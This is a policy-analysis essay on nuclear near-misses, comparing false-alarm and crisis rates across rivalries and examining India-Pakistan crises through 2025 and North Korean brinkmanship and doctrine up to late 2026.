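The superpowers dominate both lists, but their 44 incidents in the longer one did not all arise from their rivalry. In several, American officials considered or studied nuclear strikes on enemies without nuclear weapons, including in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s and in Iraq in 1990.

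False alarms are the category most skewed toward the superpowers. Baum and colleagues list 15, of which ten are American, four Soviet or Russian and one French. In the French case, in 1966, a short circuit made a display show a launch order, and a bomber took off with a live nuclear weapon.

### Near-misses per year of rivalry

Raw totals of near-misses make the newer nuclear states look safer, because their rivalries have had less time to go wrong. A fairer measure is near-misses per year in which both sides had the bomb. By the time of the Chatham House study, the superpowers had been nuclear rivals for 65 years, counting from the first Soviet test in 1949. India and Pakistan had been open nuclear rivals for 16, counting from Pakistan's tests in 1998.

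| Rivalry | Near-misses | Years | Near-misses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpowers, including Britain's 1962 case | 10 | 65 | 0.15 |
| The same, with three October 1962 entries merged | 8 | 65 | 0.12 |
| India and Pakistan | 2 | 16 | 0.13 |

On this list, the two rivalries produced near-misses at about the same rate. The two South Asian cases are the Kargil crisis of 1999 and the standoff of 2001–02.

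The two cases involving India and Pakistan are far too few to establish a rate. If near-misses occur independently and at a steady pace, the 95 per cent range is about 0.02 to 0.45 a year for India and Pakistan, and about 0.07 to 0.28 for the superpowers, which had ten cases. The South Asian rate could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth of the superpowers' central figure to three times that figure.

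The longer list gives a different answer. Baum and colleagues list 41 superpower incidents in the 69 years to 2018, or 0.6 a year, excluding three that began before 1949. They list two for India and Pakistan in 20 years, or 0.1 a year. Much of that sixfold gap comes from what the list includes. Baum and colleagues expect they found a relatively large share of American incidents, because the United States is relatively open and researchers have studied it closely. The shorter list is better for comparing serious crises, but it is still a poor basis for saying which rivalry was more dangerous.

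The rates also give equal weight to different kinds of events. Both South Asian cases were conflicts that might have escalated, with leaders making decisions over weeks or months. Four of the superpowers' cases were false alarms that lasted minutes. A superpower near-miss could have led to a much larger war.

### Luck, disobedience or working safeguards?

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals prevented disaster more than once by using their own judgement, often against the rules, and that the chance of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than most people had assumed. Bruno Tertrais, in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), reached nearly the opposite conclusion after examining 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents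 came close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin is also sceptical, writing in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

The evidence for disobedience is weaker than the evidence for luck. Petrov is the clearest example of disobedience, though his superiors may have known about the alarm. The officers who handled the moonrise and training-tape alarms followed their procedures and looked for confirmation.

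A spy case from November 1962 allows an unusually direct comparison between withholding a false warning and passing it on. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer secretly working for Britain and the United States, had a telephone signal for warning of an imminent Soviet attack. The signal came after the Soviets had arrested him. The British officer who received it, Gervase Cowell, guessed that Penkovsky had been caught and did not tell London, though he was supposed to. The American officer passed the warning on, and his superiors checked it and concluded it was false. Neither choice led to an alert, so Cowell's disobedience may have made no difference.

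Near-misses are hard to interpret because each shows both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. If each of the 15 false alarms had an 18 per cent chance of leading to war, the world would still have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through all of them, so the absence of war does not rule out a risk that high. It is also consistent with a risk of one in a million per alarm. If there were really 1,000 alarms, all harmless, the same calculation would put the upper limit at about 0.3 per cent per alarm. In both cases, multiplying the number of alarms by the upper limit gives about three expected wars over the whole period. Finding more false alarms in the archives therefore does not by itself show that war was more likely, because the safeguards also held each time.

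A better way to judge each incident is to count the checks that were left when it ended. By that measure, Goldsboro came very close to a nuclear explosion, though it was a long way from a nuclear war. The moonrise alarm was not close to either. Petrov's case falls in between, since the general staff and the Soviet leader would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch.

Counting the remaining checks assumes that they would have worked. Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, disputes that assumption. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* he argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Lewis and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems produce "normal accidents", each different enough from the last that fixing one fault does little to prevent the next. For example, the chip failure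 caused a false alarm seven months after the training tape did.

The harmless alarms also happened mostly in calmer times. Officers dismissed a missile warning caused by the moon while Khrushchev was in New York, but they might have been slower to do so in the middle of the Cuban crisis. Our survival is also biased evidence of how dangerous the alarms were, because a large enough war would have left nobody to compile the lists of near-misses.

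Tertrais is more convincing about most of the individual alarms, which people dismissed while other checks were still in place. That does not justify confidence about the next one, because the record contains little evidence of how officers would handle a false alarm in a severe crisis. Deterrence does not justify that confidence either, since the threat of retaliation does little to restrain a leader who believes the enemy has already fired. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) gives deterrence part of the credit for the absence of nuclear war since 1945 but warns against counting on it to continue.

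### What secrecy leaves out

The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that any list of close calls is biased and incomplete because governments keep much of the evidence classified. He suggests that a fuller list could help set a minimum for the risk. It would set a minimum for the number of incidents, but the risk also depends on how close each one came to catastrophe.

The bias affects even the comparison between the superpowers. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command and control, said false alarms were frequent because Soviet warning technology was unreliable. Yet the 15 known cases include more than twice as many American alarms as Soviet and Russian ones. The full details of the false alarm Petrov handled became public only many years later. Lewis and colleagues warn against penalising the United States and Britain for releasing more information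 than others.

Much less is known about the newer nuclear states. Israel has published no official records of how it controls its weapons, and Pakistan has never fully explained how it stores its own in peacetime. Lewis and colleagues found less information about North Korea than about any other nuclear state. The incidents on record for these three countries and India are all wars, crises or public threats, which are hard to hide. Neither list includes a technical false alarm or weapon accident from any of the four.

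One explanation is that these states have had less that could go wrong, because they have far fewer weapons to handle and India and Pakistan have mostly kept warheads apart from missiles. Another is that they have had accidents and kept them secret. Both are probably partly true, but we can't tell from the lists how much each contributes. Because of secrecy, the proliferators have probably had more near-misses than are recorded, perhaps by a larger proportion than the United States has.

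China has no reported near-miss either, although its forces, including its first nuclear units, went on alert during the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. Beijing later said that Lin Biao, Mao Zedong's chosen successor, had given the order without authority, but many analysts doubt this. The launch-on-warning system China appears to be building would expose it to the kind of false alarm that has so far come almost entirely from the superpowers. American officials tried and failed to reach Beijing by hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001.

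## How close have India and Pakistan come to nuclear war?

Lewis and colleagues list two near-misses in South Asia. Both began when armed men attacked or seized Indian territory, and neither involved a technical fault. The underlying dispute is older than either country's nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan emerged from the partition of British India in 1947, and both claim Kashmir, a mainly Muslim region in the Himalayas. Each holds part of it, and their armies face each other there across a ceasefire line called the Line of Control.

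Yusuf and Zeb (2026) count six militarised crises between India and Pakistan from their nuclear tests in May 1998 to May 2025. They wrote their paper, *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022, so the paper reflects an insider's knowledge of Pakistani decisions and, in places, a Pakistani view of Indian ones.

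### What sets this pair apart

Islamabad and New Delhi are less than 700 kilometres apart, and a ballistic missile could fly between them in under ten minutes. A leader in either capital who waited for confirmation of a warning might get it only when the warhead landed. The short flight time has been less dangerous so far because both countries have mostly kept their warheads apart from their missiles.

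Most of the crises began when militants attacked Indian targets. In 2008, an attack by just ten gunmen caused one. India accuses Pakistan of sponsoring the militant groups, and Pakistan denies it. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood argues that terrorism, disputed territory and communal passions make India and Pakistan more prone to sudden violence than the Cold War rivals were.

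The two countries also have opposite policies on using nuclear weapons first. India, which has the larger economy and army, promises not to do so. Under its 2003 doctrine, it will respond with "massive" retaliation to a nuclear attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. Pakistan has not ruled out first use, because it relies on that threat to offset India's conventional strength. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear organisation, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India seized a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within. Yusuf and Zeb find this reassuring because all four situations are extreme.

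Indian planners then looked for ways to fight below those thresholds. One idea, known as Cold Start, was to send armoured columns a short way into Pakistan before outsiders could intervene. Pakistan answered with "full-spectrum deterrence", which includes the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that it first tested in 2011.

The Nasr, Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile, makes a small war more likely to escalate. Pakistan could fire one at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, and India has promised a massive response even to that. If India means it, a single battlefield weapon would start a general nuclear war. But if Pakistan's generals think India is bluffing, they have less reason not to fire. To be useful, the missiles also have to be near the front, where advancing troops might overrun them, which gives commanders a reason to ask early for permission to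 fire.

### Seven crises

The table gives the outline of each crisis, including one from 1990, when neither country had openly declared itself a nuclear power.

| Crisis | Trigger | Highest military step | Nuclear signals | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Uprising in Indian-held Kashmir | Both armies move forces near the border | Disputed reports that Pakistan readied weapons | American envoy's visit; both sides pull back |
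| Kargil, May–July 1999 | Pakistani troops seize heights across the Line of Control | Ground war, with Indian air strikes on India's side of the line | Pakistani threat; American reports of weapon preparations | Indian gains; American pressure on Pakistan to withdraw |
| December 2001–October 2002 | Attack on India's parliament, then on an army camp | India mobilises nearly 800,000 troops; Pakistan mobilises too | Missile tests and talk of first use | American mediation; Pakistan acts against militants |
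| Mumbai, November–December 2008 | Gunmen leave 174 people dead | Alerts and limited troop movements | None | American diplomacy; Pakistan arrests suspects |
| Uri, September 2016 | Militants kill 19 soldiers at an army camp | Indian commando raids across the line, which Pakistan denies | A Pakistani minister's threat | Pakistan's denial removes the need to retaliate |
| Balakot, February 2019 | Suicide bomber kills at least 40 Indian paramilitaries | Air strikes and an air battle; India readies missiles | Pakistan convenes its nuclear command | Pakistan returns a captured pilot; American mediation |
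| May 2025 | Gunmen kill 26 people, mostly tourists | Missile and drone strikes on military bases in both countries | Pakistan calls, then cancels, a meeting of its nuclear command | Ceasefire over the military hotline after American pressure |

Conventional fighting between India and Pakistan has become more severe since 2008, while nuclear threats have become rarer than in 2002. Optimists take this to mean that the two governments have learned to fight without coming close to using nuclear weapons, while pessimists think they have grown bolder because nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

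### 1990, Kargil and the 2001–02 standoff

The fear of war between India and Pakistan was real in 1990, and President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals that May to ease tensions. But the evidence of nuclear preparations is thin. The case that it was a nuclear crisis rests largely on Seymour Hersh's 1993 report in *The New Yorker* that Pakistan had put nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. The American ambassadors to India and Pakistan during the crisis later disputed the nuclear part of his story.

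Kargil is harder to dismiss. Over the winter of 1998–99 Pakistani soldiers, whom Pakistan passed off as militants, occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control. India fought to retake them but ordered its air force not to cross into Pakistani-held territory, which kept the war in one sector. At the end of May Pakistan's foreign secretary said Pakistan would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend itself. Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing nuclear weapons for possible use. When Clinton raised this with Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, on 4 July, Sharif seemed taken aback. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied any such preparation.

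The American government has not released the intelligence, and Riedel may have read too much into it. If he was right, Pakistan's army had taken the first steps towards using nuclear weapons without the prime minister's knowledge. There is no comparable first-hand testimony of physical preparations by Pakistan in any later crisis.

The 2001–02 standoff lasted ten months and twice came close to a large conventional war. India planned a commando operation in January and several attacks to seize ground in Kashmir. In May, after militants killed 31 people in an attack on a bus and an army camp, Pakistani intelligence thought an Indian attack was almost inevitable. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days, and its ambassadors in Washington and at the United Nations pointed out that it had no policy against using nuclear weapons first. India had recalled its ambassador,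 and the hotline between the two armies' operations chiefs was out of use.

The two governments also sent reassuring signals. On 1 January 2002, with the armies mobilising, each gave the other the coordinates of its nuclear facilities, as required by a long-standing agreement not to attack them. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's ruler, said repeatedly that no sane person could think of nuclear war. Both sides directed much of what they said at Washington, which needed Pakistan's bases and supply routes for its war in Afghanistan. The harshest exchange came in December 2002, after India had pulled its troops back. Musharraf warned that any Indian advance would have led to something other than a conventional war, and India's defence minister replied that after an Indian response "there will be no Pakistan".

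If India had attacked, it might soon have captured enough territory to approach Kidwai's first threshold. Pakistan's leaders would then have been deciding whether to use nuclear weapons while losing a war, though they would still have had to assemble and disperse the weapons first.

### From restraint to air strikes

After the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, Pakistan's national security adviser put the chance of Indian military action at 50 to 60 per cent. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, chose not to strike. Neither government made a nuclear threat, and several analysts think fear of Pakistani escalation held India back.

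The most dangerous moment came from a hoax telephone call, not from either government's policy. On 28 November a man claiming to be the Indian foreign minister called President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan and threatened an imminent attack. The caller was an al-Qaeda operative in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's military took extra precautions for hours, until the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, established that the call was fake. During the superpowers' false alarms, officers could check a radar against a satellite, but Pakistan had no trusted line to India for verifying the call.

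India's restraint ended under Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014. After the Uri attack in 2016, India announced that its special forces had struck across the Line of Control. Pakistan's defence minister had said that his country did not keep its tactical nuclear weapons for show, but the government denied that any raid had happened and so avoided having to retaliate. Some Indian officials concluded that limited strikes were now safe.

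On 26 February 2019 Indian jets bombed what India called a militant camp near Balakot, beyond Kashmir in Pakistan proper. Pakistan believed that jets of that type could carry nuclear bombs. The strike came at night, and Pakistan's leaders waited for daylight to assess the damage, which was mostly to trees. The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped weapons close to Indian military sites, deliberately missing them, according to Yusuf and Zeb. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. Indian air defences also shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing everyone aboard.

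India then readied missiles. Ajay Bisaria, India's high commissioner in Islamabad, said Pakistan had information about nine missiles, while Indian media reported six targets. Pakistan convened its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and a military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means." The crisis eased when Prime Minister Imran Khan announced that Pakistan would return the pilot.

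In his memoir, Mike Pompeo, who was then the American secretary of state, says an Indian minister told him that night that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for a strike. Pompeo says it took a few hours to convince each government that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war. Yusuf and Zeb agree that American officials had to pass on that assurance, but insist that Pakistan never believed India was about to arm its missiles with nuclear warheads. In both accounts, India and Pakistan relied on the United States to tell them what the other was doing.

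### The missile India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022, in peacetime, the Indian air force accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance. The unarmed missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan while the missile was in the air, and it admitted the accident only two days later. It later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures.

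Pakistan's air force tracked the missile but had only a few minutes to work out what it was. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. The accident happened after both main lists of near-misses came out, and it is a rare public example of a technical failure in a newer nuclear state's missile force.

The stray launch was still a long way from nuclear use. One missile looked nothing like a disarming strike, and relations were fairly calm. Had it happened in May 2025, when India was deliberately firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistan, nobody could have told that it was an accident, and the danger would have depended largely on where the missile landed.

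### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near the resort of Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. A group that India considers a front for the Pakistan-based Lashkar-e-Taiba claimed the attack and then retracted the claim. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to join an investigation, but India refused. According to *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, 2026), Modi asked for a "big, impactful" response.

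India first suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had divided the rivers between the two countries since 1960. On 7 May it struck nine sites with missiles, drones and artillery, and told Pakistan over the hotline that it was aiming only at terrorists. Pakistan shot down several Indian jets. After two days of drone attacks, India hit at least 11 military sites across Pakistan, including the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, next to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan struck back at targets in India on 10 May, and a ceasefire took hold that evening.

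*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with experts and former diplomats and officers from both countries to study how the two sides understood these events. McClafferty works for BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear risk. Indians dated the crisis from the killings at Pahalgam, so they saw the strikes of 7 May as a response. Pakistanis dated it from those strikes, so they saw their own attacks as self-defence. Each side thought it was showing restraint while the other was escalating.

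McClafferty classifies the crisis using a scheme by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, based on how strongly each side is tempted to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control events. She judged that temptation was low and control was high. This combination is known as the stability–instability paradox, because states that feel safe from nuclear war may take more risks with conventional weapons. Most of the escalation in 2025 was deliberate. But her Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how low the temptation to strike first was, and that disagreement matters more than their average view because one side's misjudgement could be enough to start a nuclear war.

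### Would it have become a nuclear war?

In his 2026 State of the Union address, President Trump said that without American efforts the fighting "would have been a nuclear war". Some of the evidence supports his claim. On 8 May Vice-President Vance called the conflict "none of our business", but within about two days he and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, were pressing both governments to stop, after American officials received what they described as alarming intelligence. India had just hit a base beside the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear forces, and Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Pakistani commanders could have seen the strike as the start of an attempt to disable their nuclear command.

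Yet nobody has said publicly what the intelligence showed. Sharif cancelled the meeting, and Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing weapons for use. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* also concluded that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. Before launching a nuclear attack, Pakistan would have had to convene its command, move warheads to their missiles or aircraft, and then decide to fire. It is not known to have completed the first step.

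Trump's claim is also true only if several events would each have led to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that without American pressure there was an even chance of a much larger round of fighting, and that such a round had a one-in-20 chance of ending in nuclear use. The overall risk of nuclear use would then have been 2.5 per cent, which is appalling for a single weekend but still means that nuclear war was very unlikely. The evidence supports the claim that American mediation helped stop a war that was getting more dangerous, but not the claim that there would have been a nuclear war without it.

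India rejects even the milder version. It says that the two armies' operations chiefs agreed on the ceasefire directly, and that the fighting stayed entirely conventional.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

New Delhi has a broader complaint, which is that outsiders' alarm works to Pakistan's advantage. If foreign governments fear nuclear war whenever India retaliates, they will press India to hold back, and militants can attack under the protection of Pakistan's bomb. Modi calls this "nuclear blackmail". Yusuf and Zeb partly bear him out, since they write that in 2002 Pakistan deliberately kept Washington worried about escalation. (They say India used the same fear that year to get Washington to lean on Pakistan.)

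Yusuf and Zeb argue mainly that Cold War logic does not fit South Asia. American and Soviet leaders made nuclear threats mostly to frighten each other, with weapons ready to fire. In the five crises they studied, from 2001 to 2025, the weapons were not ready, and Pakistan aimed many of its statements at the United States, hoping it would restrain India. Yusuf and Zeb call most of these supposed nuclear signals "noise", and consider the five episodes crises between states that happened to have nuclear weapons rather than true nuclear crises. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, also describes modest arsenals under robust command and control.

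This usefully corrects the habit of treating every missile test as a step towards war. But their five cases leave out Kargil, where the testimony about weapon preparations is strongest. They also say that provocative signalling declined with each crisis, although by their own account there was none in the Mumbai crisis, and the nuclear command met during the later Balakot crisis. "No public evidence" is a weak test when both governments keep such movements secret. *Dangerous myth of the nuclear bluff*, a commentary in the Pakistani daily The News, objects that describing the signals as noise encourages the belief that India can strike and keep control of what follows.

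A larger gap in the record is that India has not seized a large area of Pakistan or destroyed much of its army or air force in any crisis since 2002, so nobody knows how Pakistan would respond to either. The seven crises are good evidence that leaders on both sides try to stay away from those thresholds. They are much weaker evidence of whether leaders would stop after crossing one by mistake, or of what a commander with short-range missiles would do as Indian tanks approached.

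### The next crisis

In *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (*Foreign Affairs*, May 2026), Elizabeth Threlkeld, an American scholar of South Asia, argues that the next war will go further. She accepts that fighting with missiles and drones may make a deliberate nuclear strike less likely than a ground invasion would, but she worries about unintended use. Both militaries learned from the 2025 conflict to hit faster, deeper and in greater volume, and each is buying weapons and reorganising its forces to do so. Leaders will have less time to tell what an incoming missile carries or why the enemy chose a particular target. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) quotes her prediction of "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains".

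BASIC ran two simulations with Indian and Pakistani specialists in Bahrain in February 2026 to see how such a crisis might unfold. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach*, by Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, describes an "escalation cascade", in which deliberate moves and misread ones reinforce each other until the crisis goes further than anyone intended. Participants assumed their own side was defensive and the other was acting in bad faith, so they missed chances to calm the crisis. The report recommends that the two governments treat a crisis as a problem to solve together rather than as what Thomas Schelling called a competition in risk-taking.

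Simulations are weak evidence about probabilities, because the specialists taking part do not carry a prime minister's responsibility. BASIC's companion study of May 2025 uses the same two biases, so the organisers were already looking for them. Still, the simulations suggest that the temptation to use nuclear weapons can grow during a crisis, even if it is low at the start.

Three of the restraints that worked in the past are weakening. One is the practice of keeping warheads separate from missiles. India may now have about 12 warheads aboard a submarine, and in the autumn of 2026 Kidwai, by then an adviser to Pakistan's National Command Authority, said that Pakistan might review its own deployment in response, according to Indian Defence News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026). Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may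 be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026) reports that another adviser, Mazhar Jamil, told a London audience that the submarine patrols cast doubt on India's promise not to strike first. That inference is shaky, because a hidden submarine mainly protects India's ability to retaliate. But keeping weapons ready to fire at sea removes one of the delays that have made South Asian crises safer than they looked.

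Mediation is also less dependable now. The United States at first stayed out of the 2025 crisis, and Trump's boasts about the ceasefire have made it harder for an Indian government to accept his help again. American interests in Afghanistan, which once gave both sides a reason to listen to Washington, are largely gone. A superpower has reduced the danger in most crises between India and Pakistan, but the two countries cannot count on it to do so next time.

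The third is the political freedom not to retaliate. Modi has said that India will answer any terrorist attack on its own terms and will not distinguish between the attackers and a government that sponsors them. In October 2026 his defence minister, Rajnath Singh, promised a bigger strike than last time, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan issues Blunt Warning to New Delhi* (2026). India's leaders in 2008 could hold back after an attack without breaking a public promise.

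A dispute over water could also lead to war, though more slowly. About 80 per cent of Pakistan's farming depends on the Indus basin, and Pakistan says it would treat any attempt to divert its share as an act of war. Losing that water would come close to the economic strangulation on Kidwai's list. India lacks the dams to hold back most of the flow, so the threat would take years to carry out, but the treaty was still suspended in November 2026.

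An attack inside Pakistan could also trigger the next crisis. Yusuf and Zeb warn that Pakistan, which accuses India of arming separatists in its province of Balochistan, may start retaliating for attacks there. In mid-November 2026 Pakistan's army blamed Indian-backed insurgents for drone strikes that killed two soldiers in the province. India has denied similar charges before. Infobae's *Pakistán denunció un ataque con drones que mató a dos soldados* (2026) cites a count of about 60 drone attacks by armed groups in Pakistan's two western provinces in the first half of 2026, up from 13 in the same period of 2025. On 2 December gunmen killed a policeman in Pakistani-held Kashmir, and no group claimed the attack. Lebanon24's *هجوم مسلح يهز كشمير*, drawing on Agence France-Presse, mentions no fighting between the two countries after May 2025.

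## How dangerous has North Korea's brinkmanship been?

Militant attacks set off most of the crises between India and Pakistan. North Korea has more often started its crises itself, with a missile test, a threat or a quarrel over inspections, and has so far stopped short of war. This is brinkmanship, which means bargaining by raising a risk that both sides share. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how it can work between states that would both lose a war.

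A threat to start such a war on purpose is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the state that made it. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes a step, such as putting its forces on alert, that makes war a little more likely whether or not anyone later decides to fight. Both sides are then in danger until one gives way. Schelling compared the brink to a steepening slope on which two climbers roped together might slip at any point.

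The outcome of brinkmanship depends on how much risk each side will bear. Suppose a government would lose C by giving way and W in a war. If the other side will back down unless war comes first, the government does better to hold out while the chance of war is below C/W. With invented numbers, if each side would lose 100 in a war, and Washington would lose 2 by giving way but Pyongyang would lose 40, Washington should concede once the chance of war passes 2 per cent, while Pyongyang can hold out up to 40 per cent. A weak state can therefore win concessions from a strong one if it has more at stake, and North Korea's rulers think they could lose everything by giving up their weapons.

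### The strike that Washington weighed in 1994

In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear complex than it had admitted. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In May 1994 it began unloading the Yongbyon reactor's fuel, which contained enough plutonium for about five bombs.

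Under William Perry, the defence secretary, the Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb the reactor. Perry was confident that the strike would work without spreading radioactivity, but he expected North Korea to respond by attacking South Korea, whose capital, Seoul, is within range of North Korean artillery. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* (1997) that commanders told President Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops to be killed or wounded in the first 90 days of a war. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, thought a full war might kill a million people.

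Clinton preferred sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. On 16 June he was discussing reinforcements with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, would freeze the programme. In October North Korea agreed to shut the reactor in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal collapsed after 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, using centrifuge technology from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan.

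The reinforcements might have started the war even without a strike. The United States had spent months assembling an army before it attacked Iraq in 1991, and according to Oberdorfer, a North Korean officer told an American counterpart that the North would not allow such a build-up in Korea. But North Korea then had plutonium for one or two bombs at most and had never tested one. The immediate danger was a conventional war, which by Luck's estimate would have killed about a million people, a tenth of the 10 million deaths that define a nuclear catastrophe.

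### 2017 and the alarm in Hawaii

By 2017 North Korea could threaten the United States directly. Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, tested two intercontinental missiles in July. On 8 August President Trump promised "fire and fury" if the threats continued, and North Korea's military announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, a Pacific island with an American bomber base. Kim shelved the plan within a week, but he soon fired two missiles over Japan, where the authorities told residents to take shelter. On 3 September he tested a nuclear device with a yield that was probably over 100 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb.

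Later that month Trump told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" North Korea, and American bombers flew unusually far north along its coast. North Korea's foreign minister claimed the right to shoot such aircraft down, even outside his country's airspace. In October John Brennan, a former director of the CIA, suggested that the chance of a military conflict, though not a nuclear one, might be one in four or one in five.

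Neither side mobilised for a major war, which suggests that both leaders' threats went well beyond their plans. As in 1994, the greater danger was that one side would mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. According to Bob Woodward's *Fear* (2018), Trump wanted to tweet that the families of American troops were leaving South Korea, but he never did. A senior North Korean had passed on a warning that Pyongyang would take an evacuation of American civilians as a sign of imminent attack.

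On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill." A worker at the state's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise. He told investigators that he had mistaken the exercise for a real attack because the recorded script included the same words. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

The alert frightened many people but was far from starting a war. It came from a civilian system, and the military's own sensors had detected no launch. The timing was also lucky, because the two Koreas had begun talks four days earlier about the Winter Olympics in South Korea. If the alert had come the previous September, North Korean officers might have seen Americans running for shelter and wondered what the US government was about to do.

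Trump met Kim in Singapore in June 2018, but their talks broke down the next year. Kim had gained a meeting with an American president without giving up his weapons, so he had little reason to regret the risks he had taken.

### New rules for firing first

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law setting out when it would use nuclear weapons. The 2013 law it replaced allowed their use to repel or retaliate against an attack by a hostile nuclear state, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. The 2022 law also permits a first strike if North Korea detects an imminent attack on its leadership or nuclear command, even one with conventional weapons. Another clause allows nuclear use if needed to stop a war from spreading or dragging on. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean government research institute IFANS, describes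 a shift from a weapon of last resort to one North Korea might use first in a conventional war.

North Korea has also built short-range missiles suited to these rules. In 2023 it released pictures of a small warhead, the Hwasan-31, which it said could fit several of these missiles. Its forces have rehearsed nuclear strikes on ports, airbases and command posts in South Korea (Han, 2026, *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*). Han thinks the long-range missiles are meant to make the United States hesitate before joining a war in which North Korea threatens to use the short-range ones. Nobody outside the country has verified that the small warheads work, and North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since 2017.

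North Korea's arsenal is growing, though estimates of its size vary widely. South Korea's defence minister said in August 2026 that private research organisations put it at 80 to 120 warheads, but he could not confirm that range. SIPRI estimates 60. Han cites estimates that North Korea makes enough material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year. At that rate, an arsenal of 60 would double in about three to nine years.

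On 25 November 2026 Kim toured sites that make nuclear material and called for tactical weapons "across multiple domains", according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour* (2026). PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that he had just ignored Trump's offer to meet during the president's trip to Asia. Satellite images show that North Korea extended its enrichment plant at Yongbyon between mid-September and the end of October, according to Fakti.bg's *Kim Jong-un calls for broader deployment of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026). International inspectors have not been inside since 2009.

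Kim also said he would treat any attempt to deny his country's nuclear status as "an open declaration of war". South Korea has refused to recognise that status for years and no war has followed, so the phrase is a poor guide to what he would do. Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean scholar quoted in The Korea Times, thinks Kim is toughening his terms for future talks, which he would enter only as the leader of one nuclear state dealing with another.

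### Would Kim fire first?

A surprise nuclear attack would make little sense for a North Korean ruler who wants to survive, because the United States could destroy his government and he could not destroy its nuclear weapons first. The ruling family has also been careful to limit how far violence escalates. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. An international inquiry blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Later that year, North Korean artillery killed four people on a South Korean island. Neither attack led to a wider war.

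This reasoning assumes that Kim expects to survive if he holds fire. If he thought American and South Korean forces were coming to kill him, giving way would be as bad for him as war, and in Schelling's terms no risk would be too high. He might then fire short-range weapons at ports and airbases to stop an invasion, while threatening American cities to discourage retaliation. Because his arsenal is small and his warning systems are weak, he would also have to decide early, before an attack could destroy his missiles or cut him off from them.

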